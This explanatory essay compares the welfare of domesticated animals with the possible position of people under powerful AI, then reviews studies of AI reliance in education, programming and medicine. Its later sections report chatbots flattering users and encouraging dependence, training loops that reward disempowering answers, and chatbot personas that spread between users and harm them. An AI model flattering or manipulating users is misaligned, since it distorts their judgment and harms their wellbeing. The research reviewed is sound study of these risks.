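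Free-ranging dogs often die as pups. In West Bengal, Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 pups from 95 litters, and only 19 percent survived to breeding age at about seven months. People were involved in 63 percent of the deaths, for example through traffic or poisoning. Many wolf pups die young too, so these figures do not show that dogs fare worse than wolves. Free-ranging dogs can choose where to go and whom to mate with, which most pets cannot, but nobody has shown that most free-ranging dogs are happy.

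Pet dogs usually have steady food, shelter and veterinary care, but owners' tastes can harm them. Buyers like the flat faces of pugs and bulldogs, which often make it hard for the dogs to breathe. Many pets also spend most of the day alone, and animal shelters in the United States still kill hundreds of thousands of dogs and cats each year. The post's description fits well-kept pets, which are probably a minority of dogs and a tiny minority of domesticated animals. There are about 27 chickens or other poultry for every dog.

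### How American working horses disappeared

Working horses were much less secure than pets. In 1915 the United States had more than 26 million working horses and mules, according to Huxiu, and nearly 30 percent of its cropland grew oats to feed them. Steam engines had not replaced them, and railways even increased the demand for horses because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations. Cars, trucks and tractors, however, could do nearly everything that horses did. By 1960 only about 3 million remained, 88 percent fewer than in 1915, and the government then stopped counting them.

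The economist Wassily Leontief used this history to challenge the belief that new technology always creates enough new work for people. Suppose a horse does work worth $200 a year and costs $150 to keep. If a tractor can do the same work for $100, nobody will pay more than $100 for the horse's labour, so its owner loses money by keeping it, even though it can pull as much as before.

The fall in horse numbers does not show how individual horses fared. It averaged slightly less than 5 percent a year, and horses can live for 25 years or more, so owners could have achieved much of it without harming any horse, by breeding fewer foals. But they also sent many horses to slaughter for products such as glue and dog food, and an early death harms a horse that would have had a good life.

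Life may have improved for the horses that remained. Working horses often pulled heavy loads through crowded streets, and streetcar companies typically sold a horse after four or five years of work. Companion horses have since become more common, and most American horses are now kept for riding, racing or company. Some are lonely or confined, and racing injures others, but few do the exhausting work that engines took over. The American Horse Council has since estimated that there are about 7 million horses, including those away from farms, which the earlier figures left out.

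### Other animals and the reply for dogs

Huxiu suggests that cats fit the optimistic picture better than dogs, because cats came to human granaries for the mice and still depend less on people. Pigs fit it worst. They are intelligent, but people keep them mainly for meat. Huxiu describes research by the psychologists Steve Loughnan and Brock Bastian, who showed people a picture of an animal. Participants rated its intelligence, emotions and capacity for pain lower if they believed it was about to go to slaughter than if they believed it would stay on the farm. How people use an animal can therefore affect whether they notice its suffering.

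A defender of the dog comparison can answer that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to eat people and little need for their muscles. Dogs are then the relevant case, because people keep pets for the animals' own sake and developers are trying to build AI that cares about people. Unlike wolves, people can also shape the values of AI before it becomes more powerful than they are. If the alternative is extinction, the life of a pet is clearly better.

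This is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that AI will care about people and continue to do so. The history of dogs cannot support that assumption, because it only shows what happens to animals whose keepers already like them. An AI that neither cared about people nor needed anything from them might have no reason to keep them, and might harm them without hostility, as builders of roads and dams destroy ants' nests.

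Even under a caring AI, people might object to the arrangement in a way that dogs do not. Teslo argues that the optimistic visions leave little room for self-determination. If a good human life includes having a say in how one lives, perfect food, health and entertainment would not fully replace that.

### Whether animals chose domestication

The journalist Stephen Budiansky made a related argument about farm animals in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), subtitled *Why Animals Chose Domestication*. He argued that as the last Ice Age ended, some adaptable species did better near human settlements than away from them. Animals that tolerated people left more offspring, so the species in effect chose domestication rather than simply being captured and enslaved. Wild cattle died out, while cattle under human protection spread across the world.

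The idea that animals "chose" domestication has considerable support as an account of how some domestication began. Red junglefowl, for example, came to rice fields by themselves. But "chose" describes the result of selection over many generations, and no animal agreed to anything. The philosopher Clare Palmer has objected to the idea of a contract between people and domesticated animals because a contract requires parties who can understand its terms and refuse them. The terms have also changed. A junglefowl at the edge of a rice field could fly away, but a broiler cannot leave its shed, and its body could hardly cope with life outside.

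A deeper objection is that a species has no experiences. A lame chicken is in just as much pain if there are a billion more chickens. Population growth is a gain for the lineage, so it cannot compensate for the suffering of individual animals.

Budiansky's defenders can respond that most farm animals would never have existed without farming. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen joked that nobody had a greater interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Henry Salt, a campaigner for animals, replied that an animal that never exists loses nothing. Philosophers still disagree about whether bringing someone into existence can be a benefit. Those who believe it can be a benefit usually require the life to be worth living, which cannot be determined from the number of animals.

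### What predicts how well an animal lives

The purpose for which people keep an animal strongly affects its welfare, because it determines which kinds of suffering cost them something.

| Animal | What people want from it | When its suffering costs them | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler | Meat | When it dies early or grows less | Other foods, though demand is still rising |
| Working horse | Labour | When it cannot work and is expensive to replace | Engines |
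| Pet dog | Company | When the owner notices and cares | No close one so far |
| Free-ranging dog | Often nothing | Rarely | None needed |

A farmer has much more reason to prevent a disease that kills broilers before slaughter than to prevent pain in birds that still reach full weight. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that a slower-growing bird, slaughtered at 56 days, would need 27 percent more feed energy than a fast-growing one. Suppose feed for an ordinary bird costs $1.50 and the grown bird sells for $3. The slower breed then adds about 40 cents to the feed bill. If it also reduced deaths from 5 percent of birds to 2 percent, the farmer would save at most 9 cents per bird. The farmer would lose money by switching unless buyers paid more for better welfare.

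The same study found that even at the apparent biological limit, broilers would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner. Breeders therefore have little room to make the birds grow faster, but competition still gives them a reason to maintain current growth rates.

A substitute for an animal's work or products mainly affects how many of the animals people keep. Engines reduced the number of horses and also ended most of their hard work, so average welfare could rise as the population fell. A good substitute for chicken meat might do the same for chickens. Welfare also depends on how easily an owner can replace one animal with another, because an owner who can cheaply buy another horse loses less by working the first one to exhaustion.

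People living under powerful AI therefore could not rely on their usefulness to protect them. They could still suffer in ways that did not affect their output, or be replaced by a cheaper substitute.

Laws can protect animals even when their suffering does not reduce their keepers' profits. The European Union banned the barren battery cage for laying hens from 2012, so egg producers had to pay for more space whether or not it increased their output. Hens depended on human sympathy for this change, whereas people can still write their own protections and decide how much power to give AI.

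## Breeding experiments and human genetics: selection for tameness

People can protect themselves from a powerful AI only if they are willing to resist it. Most domesticated animals are less fearful of people and less aggressive toward them than their wild relatives. Breeding experiments show how quickly selection can produce this tameness, and some researchers think humans went through a similar change without a breeder.

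### The Russian farm-fox experiment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness. He suspected that early farmers had favoured tame animals of every species, and that other common traits of domesticated animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats, were by-products of that selection.

Lyudmila Trut, in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, describes the test that decided which foxes could breed. Wearing thick gloves, Trut approached each cage, opened the door and put a stick inside. The calmest foxes scored highest. The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, report that about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of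 the females in the tame line became parents in each generation.

Most of the first foxes attacked or cowered. By the fourth and fifth generations, some pups wagged their tails when Trut approached. In the sixth, 2 percent of the foxes sought human contact, whining and licking like dogs. By 2017, after 58 generations, about 70 percent did. The tame foxes also had lower stress hormone levels, so captivity may be easier for them.

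The researchers bred a second line for aggression and used it to check that the difference in behaviour was genetic. Trut moved embryos between pregnant tame and aggressive females so that each litter contained pups of both kinds. She used coat colour to tell them apart. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive female growled at her tame foster pups when they ran to greet people, and threw them back into the nest.

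### Where the foxes came from

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes in Belyaev's experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeding began in the 1880s. Popular accounts often leave out this history and say that the experiment turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. Wild foxes rarely bred in captivity, and females often ate their young, so calmer animals probably left more descendants. Photographs from 1922 show farm foxes that let people hold and feed them. In 1928 a promoter of the fur industry sent 65 pairs to Russia. DNA from 24 foxes in Belyaev's experiment matched the Canadian population.

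Belyaev selected for a tendency that some of the foxes already had, which helps explain the fast results. An attempt to start with wild river otters failed because few of them bred in captivity.

Several of the supposed by-products also existed in Canada before Belyaev's experiment. Lord and colleagues give these frequencies for the Russian foxes:

| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | Seen earlier in Canada |
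|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears that stay floppy past three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Selection for tameness could have made existing traits more common, but it cannot have created them. Chance could also have made them more common, because both populations descended from few animals. Belyaev's team tried to limit the effect of chance by avoiding matings between close relatives and bringing in foxes from other farms.

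The unselected foxes were also a poor substitute for wild ones. Kistner and colleagues measured 73 skulls and found that tame and unselected foxes differed very little in skull shape. Wild foxes from eastern Canada and Maine differed about three times as much from either group, and their braincases were about 7 percent larger relative to skull size. Most of the change in the skull therefore seems to have happened on farms before Belyaev began selecting for tameness.

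### The dispute over shared traits

The domestication syndrome is the set of traits that many domesticated animals are said to share. Lord and colleagues compared ten published descriptions of it and found no trait that appeared in all ten. They set three conditions for counting a trait as part of the syndrome. It must appear or spread quickly when selection for tameness begins, it must be more common in the selected population, and tamer individuals within that population must be more likely to have it. They found no species in which any trait reported in the foxes met all three conditions.

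Melinda Zeder replied in *Straw Foxes* (2020) that finding these traits in foxes that people had already farmed for decades is no evidence against the syndrome, according to Gleeson and Wilson's *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023). In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues objected that the three conditions were too strict and excluded changes that nearly all domesticated animals share. The conditions do make selection for tameness, one proposed explanation of the syndrome, part of its definition.

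In *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, Wright's group (Johnsson et al., 2021) defends only a short list of shared changes: behaviour, colour, and the size and composition of the body and brain. The paper adds that these do not always change in the same direction. It is therefore fairly certain that domesticated animals often change in overlapping ways, but much less certain that tameness causes all of the changes.

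The best recent evidence linking tameness to the relative sizes of parts of the brain comes from red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Guerrero-Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl*, bred one line for high fear of humans and another for low fear over eight generations, then crossed the two. The genome regions that affected fear also affected the relative sizes of parts of the brain, and some of the same regions distinguish domestic chickens from junglefowl. Either the same genes influence both traits, or different genes lie so close together that birds usually inherit them together.

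### Two explanations for the traits

The neural crest is a group of cells in the early embryo that spread through the body and form pigment cells, much of the face, and parts of the glands that control fear and stress. In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that selection for tameness favours animals in which fewer of these cells form or reach their destinations. These animals would have a weaker stress response, but they might also have white patches where pigment cells are missing, shorter faces, smaller teeth and floppy ears.

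Gleeson and Wilson think that the traits have several separate causes, all related to reproduction. Captive males no longer have to fight for mates, so horns and large teeth are much less useful. Females have fewer males to choose from. Regular food and protection from predators change how often females can breed, and the stress of captivity favours females that can raise young despite it. The neural crest contributes to so many of the features involved in mating and breeding that it would often seem to be the cause even if it were not.

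An experiment that started with wild-caught rats supports this view. Helen King and Henry Donaldson bred the rats for 25 generations to study the effects of captivity, and did not try to tame them. Only six of the first 20 wild females bred. Later generations were fully fertile and had lost their fear of people, and some had new coat colours or shortened tails. Tameness can therefore evolve simply because nervous animals breed badly in cages.

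The two explanations differ over whether tameness and the other traits should occur together in individual animals. If neural crest changes cause both, tamer animals should tend to have more white fur. But in rats selected for tameness, white spotting and reduced fear were not inherited together. Domestication traits also appeared in the foxes that Belyaev's team selected for aggression. Both findings count against tameness as the only cause, though Gleeson and Wilson acknowledge that an explanation with several causes is harder to test.

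Some evidence fits both accounts. Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, measured raccoons in photographs from the public and found that urban raccoons had snouts 3.56 percent shorter than rural ones. They interpret this as support for the neural crest hypothesis. But changes in how raccoons breed or what they eat in cities could also explain the difference, and photographs can't show whether it is inherited. The main analysis used only 172 pictures, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

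### Human self-domestication

Self-domestication is selection for reduced aggression within a species, without another species controlling its breeding. Wrangham (2019) argues in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that this happened to humans because groups of men killed the most violent among them.

The argument depends on a distinction between reactive aggression, such as lashing out at a rival, and proactive aggression, which is planned. Among chimpanzees and many other primates, a male who wins fights can dominate the group and tends to father more offspring than any other male. In humans, language let weaker men agree on a target and a plan, then kill the bully at little risk to themselves. Over many generations, hot-tempered men left fewer descendants, while the ability to plan violence survived.

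Observers have recorded executions among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and bullies were common victims. Wrangham also reports that physical aggression is 100 to 1,000 times less frequent within human groups than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. The evidence for timing comes from skulls. The earliest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brows than earlier humans had.

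Brian Hare puts more weight on the advantages of friendliness. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, quote his view that selection in late human evolution favoured "intragroup prosociality over aggression", where prosociality means friendly and helpful behaviour. Hare also suggests that larger brains gave people more self-control. Wrangham objects that friendliness alone would not stop a strong, violent man from taking what others had gathered, as male lions take meat from females, so friendly people would first need a way to restrain him. The two accounts are compatible if executing such men made it safe to be friendly.

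Wrangham's account is hard to test. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham as saying that it is impossible to quantify how often such killings happened. Wrangham also accepts that the skull changes might be separate adaptations unrelated to aggression. Softer, cooked food, for example, could have favoured smaller teeth and jaws. The fox skulls strengthen this objection, because a large increase in tameness barely changed them.

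Brain size is even weaker evidence. DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed 985 skulls and concluded that human brains had shrunk about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on one another's knowledge. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such decrease. More than half of the skulls came from the past century, which left few from the period in question. Even if brains did shrink 3,000 years ago, that was far too late to be part of a change that began 300,000 years earlier.

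### The BAZ1B study

In *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region*, Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019) looked for genetic evidence of self-domestication. People with Williams syndrome, who lack one copy of 28 neighbouring genes, tend to be unusually friendly and have distinctive faces. One of the missing genes, BAZ1B, helps control the neural crest.

The researchers grew neural crest cells from people with the syndrome, people with an extra copy of the same region, and people with neither condition. They then reduced the activity of BAZ1B by about 40 or 70 percent. The activity of 448 other genes changed with it, including genes that influence the shape of the face. The researchers also compared modern human DNA with that of Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups. They found that, in modern humans, changes in gene regulation were especially common in BAZ1B and the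 genes it influences.

Zanella and colleagues called this the first empirical validation of human self-domestication. It is good evidence that BAZ1B helps shape the face, and some evidence that its network changed in our lineage. But the experiment used cultured cells, so it could not show that these changes made people less aggressive. Inferring behaviour from faces assumes that the neural crest hypothesis is correct. Chiu, in *基因證據指早期人類曾自我馴化 變得攻擊性較低、合作性增強*, reports that even two of the hypothesis's originators were cautious. Wrangham warned against overestimating the importance of one gene, and Fitch doubted how similar human self-domestication was to animal domestication.

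Humans would not count as domesticated in Purugganan's sense under either Wrangham's account or Hare's, because in both accounts people did the selecting rather than another species. Self-domestication is therefore a possible precedent for people becoming more docile, but not for another party breeding them for docility.

### What AI might select for

AI could affect human evolution by changing which inherited traits help people have children, even without controlling who has them. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explored this in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* (2024). TUN's *How AI Might Influence Human Evolution Over Time* lists brain size, attention spans and social interactions among the things Brooks expects to change. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Brooks writes that evolution could alter or even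 eliminate some of the human traits people value most.

Brooks acknowledges that this is uncertain, and calls predicting evolution "a mug's game" in an article that PsyPost also published. Neuroscience News quotes the phrase "often with considerable speculation" from the paper's description of its method, and reports that cultural effects may outweigh genetic ones in the near term.

Each prediction requires a link between an inherited trait and the number of children people have. Smaller brains could evolve if AI did so much of people's thinking that a large brain no longer helped them raise children but still used energy and made birth more dangerous. But if an app shortens someone's attention span, their children do not inherit the change.

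It isn't clear which way selection would act. If people strongly drawn to AI companions had fewer children as a result, selection would favour people less drawn to them. AI could then make the population more resistant to its influence over time, even if many people in each generation were lonely.

### How long genetic docility would take

Breeders estimate the speed of such changes with a simple formula, the breeder's equation:

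R = h²S

S measures the strength of selection on a trait. It is the difference between the parents' average and the average of their whole generation, with parents weighted by their number of offspring. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. R is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

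Suppose that docility has a heritability of 0.3 and that people who are one standard deviation more docile than average have 5 percent more children. Selection for docility is then 0.05 standard deviations per generation, and average docility would rise by 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015 standard deviations, per generation. After one generation, the average person would be more docile than 50.6 percent of people today, instead of 50 percent.

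At a rate of 0.015 standard deviations per generation, docility would take about 67 generations to shift by one standard deviation, or roughly 1,700 to 2,000 years at 25 to 30 years per generation. The average person would then be more docile than 84 percent of people today.

The table compares this with two other cases, using the same heritability. One assumes that a group always kills the most aggressive 1 percent of men before they have children. The other assumes that only the most docile 5 percent of men and 20 percent of women have children, as in the fox experiment.

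| Selection on people | Strength (standard deviations) | Generations for a shift of one standard deviation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent more children per standard deviation of docility | 0.05 | 67 | 1,700 to 2,000 |
| Killing the most aggressive 1 percent of men | 0.013 | About 250 | 6,200 to 7,400 |
| The fox experiment's breeding rule | 1.73 | 2 | 50 to 60 |

The second case shows that Wrangham's idea does not require frequent killing. Even if selection had been ten times weaker, 300,000 years would have been more than enough. The idea still lacks evidence that such killings continued for that long and mostly removed men with an inherited tendency to violence.

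The third case shows why the foxes are a misleading guide to how fast people might change. Foxes can breed at one year old, so 58 generations took 58 years. The same number of human generations would take about 1,450 to 1,740 years. Matching the foxes' rate of change per generation would mean preventing 95 percent of men and 80 percent of women from having children, and even then a large shift would take half a century.

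The 67-generation estimate also assumes that the direction and strength of selection stay constant. By Lo and Zhao's figures for the length of an AI generation, AI would go through roughly 1,700 to 8,000 generations in that time. The systems at the end might have little in common with those at the beginning, and could favour quite different human traits.

Unless someone deliberately breeds or genetically engineers people, any large increase in docility toward AI over the next few decades would therefore have to come from learning, culture or institutions. People may learn to defer to a system that is usually right, and children may copy adults who do. An employer could introduce or drop a rule that staff must follow an AI system's advice within a week.

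## Trials and usage records: what reliance on AI does to people

Habits and skills can change within weeks, so researchers can already study such changes in people who use AI. They need to measure performance both with and without AI, because one can improve while the other gets worse. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm.

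### Three trials of AI tutors

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Researchers asked teachers in half of the 48 classes to use the chatbot Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The teachers introduced a topic, had students work on it with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. These classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of classes with ordinary lessons, enough to move a middle-ranked student to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong in maths gained the most.

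Gemini gave direct solutions in only about 2 percent of its messages, which left much of the work to the students. But these classes also had shared tablets or computers and a new lesson format, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from AI. The size of the gain is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49.

Oreopoulos and Low studied remedial maths sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Students in randomly chosen grades practised on the online platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on other research. The typical student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17 percent of the sessions where they made a mistake.

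In the third trial, at the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer an AI tutor that drew on their course materials (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*). Among classes in the same course, students with access received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it and participated much less in online activities. Across all courses, grades were an estimated 0.29 standard deviations lower with access, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

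Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor caused the decline, because only about 15 percent of students with access ever used it. If the whole decline came from those students, their grades would have to have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. Offering the tutor might have changed how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors might have differed by chance. The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring, because the tool simply answered students' questions by default, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students toward an answer.

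The same researcher, Jing Liu, also studied 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona (Barshay 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Half of them regularly used an AI maths tutor that could talk to them through a cartoon of their own teacher. Regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students, but they may already have been more motivated.

The clearest evidence that AI can improve what students can do without it comes from a larger university trial. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations in classes whose instructors designed their own ways of using AI. Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students could not use AI on them.

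### Programmers learning with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to InfoQ (2026).

All 26 programmers who used AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 who worked without it ran out of time. But the AI group was only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

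Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Groups that had it write or repair their code averaged between 24 and 39 percent. Groups that asked it to explain the code or the underlying concepts averaged between 65 and 86 percent, about as well as people without AI or better. Each group had only two to seven members, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable.

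The gap between the AI group and the others was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI system's work. In the models of mutualism, rewards favour helpful partners only if the other side can tell helpers from cheats. So people who learn less about a task may also become worse at choosing a good system to do it.

The programmers had learned less than they would have without AI, rather than losing a skill they already had. In a separate experiment, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask for AI help. Making help cheaper led them to ask more often, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

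Records of larger groups show similar patterns but leave the cause uncertain. Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, describes a comparison of AI users and non-users among 26,000 Chinese students, but students who were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that did not enforce limits on AI. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of major contests, probably because programmers have to qualify for these contests without AI, which keeps out those who had let AI do their practice for them.

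### Doctors working without AI after using it

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not.

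Zhou also reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors' unaided performance before and after they began using AI. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. The study's 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

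The overall effect on patients then depends on how often doctors have AI available. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, and getting used to it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Doctors would find more adenomas than before only if they had AI in more than 43 percent of examinations.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If doctors in those trials had already come to rely on AI, they would have done worse without it than doctors who had never used it. The same problem arose with Jeon's amoebae, which needed their bacteria but had not clearly gained from them.

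The Polish result is weak evidence of skill loss. The before and after groups of patients differed in sex and sedation use, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

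| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the more experienced doctors performed significantly differently from before they had AI. Three of the less experienced doctors, those who had found polyps least often before AI, did few of the examinations after it was removed, which raised the group's average. The group's apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors.

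Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did not benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it. The results also don't rule out a fall among these doctors from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

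### Lost skills and lost genes

Bacteria can rarely regain a lost gene, but a person who has lost a skill can practise again, ask a teacher or read a book. Some lost skills may not matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

Skills can still vanish from a population if nobody trains new people. If a profession of 1,000 people stopped training newcomers and 25 members retired each year after 40-year careers, 750 would remain after ten years, all as capable as before. Researchers who tested only working members would find no decline. After 40 years nobody would be left to teach the skill, although books and recordings might help people rebuild it. Similarly, in the mice on a low-fibre diet, bacteria that were rare in the parents often failed to reach the pups.

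*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers cannot yet detect a loss of this kind. Records of AI use cover millions of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Experiments can measure how people acquire new skills, but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding skills on a large scale.

Skill loss also differs from Black Queen dynamics because people lose skills by not practising them, whether or not this affects how many children they have. None of these trials measured fitness, and most recorded test scores or detection rates, which are poor measures of welfare.

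The technology also changes faster than researchers can study it. Google updated Gemini during the trial in Sierra Leone. The programmers had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from systems that write code without needing detailed questions.

### Handing over judgment

Relying on AI for personal decisions may be riskier than relying on it for navigation. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

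Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 cases in every billion conversations. Risks were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and appeared to send them with few changes. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.

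The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. A few users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, and one said "it wasn't me". Moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might reflect a change in who submitted ratings or growing trust in AI, as well as changes in Claude.

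Experiments give firmer evidence about flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

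Emotional dependence is harder to study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

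### How users' choices change the system

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between people and AI. Users make choices, developers train AI on data about those choices, and the trained system influences what users choose next. Recommendation systems, which select the videos or products that people see online, work this way.

The same loop could make chatbots more flattering without anyone intending it. Suppose users approve 60 percent of answers that agree with them and 50 percent of answers that challenge them. Training on these ratings makes the chatbot more agreeable. If users then get used to agreement and approve only 40 percent of challenging answers, the next round of training makes it even more agreeable.

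Sharma and colleagues found evidence for parts of this loop. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. One such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer. The study did not follow the same people over time, so it cannot show whether their preferences changed in response.

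The loop resembles coevolution because each side changes in response to the other, but people change through learning rather than genetics. The loop can therefore complete a cycle within months, and people can interrupt it. For example, developers could ask users a month later whether they were glad they took the advice, and train on those answers instead.

### Whether social media became a parasite

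The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argues that social media began as a mutualist and became a parasite. Early networks helped people stay in touch with friends. Companies that earned money from advertising then had reason to keep the features that held users' attention longest, whether or not users benefited. On this account, social media changed like the bacteria in fertilized clover fields, which evolved into worse partners for the clover.

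One experiment supports the claim that many users are worse off. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave it. Students therefore valued TikTok when others were using it, even though many would have preferred a world without it.

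This experiment measured students' preferences at a single time, so it cannot show that social media was once better for its users. It also did not measure fitness, so it cannot show that social media is a parasite in the strict sense. Brooks's account is more useful as a warning about incentives. A chatbot company that earned more the longer people talked would have the same reason as social media companies to hold their attention.

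### Chatbot personas that users spread

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) applies the idea of parasitism to the personas that chatbots adopt in conversation. Lopez searched Reddit and other websites for people who believed their chatbot had become conscious. Many cases began in the spring of 2025 with GPT-4o. The personas often spoke in mystical language about spirals. Some users posted texts called "seeds" or "spores" meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats.

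Calling these personas parasitic draws attention to how they spread, without implying that they want anything. A persona that passes between strangers through online posts can keep spreading even if no user stays well for long, much as the jellyfish algae became harmful when they could move between unrelated hosts. A persona that had its users posting constantly for a month before they broke down could spread further than one that quietly helped a single person for years.

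However, Lopez's cases do not establish parasitism. They come from people who posted in public, so they cannot show how common such personas are or how often users are harmed. The cases describe harm to users' welfare, and the effect of that harm on their fitness is unknown. Some users may already have been in crisis when they began talking to the chatbot.

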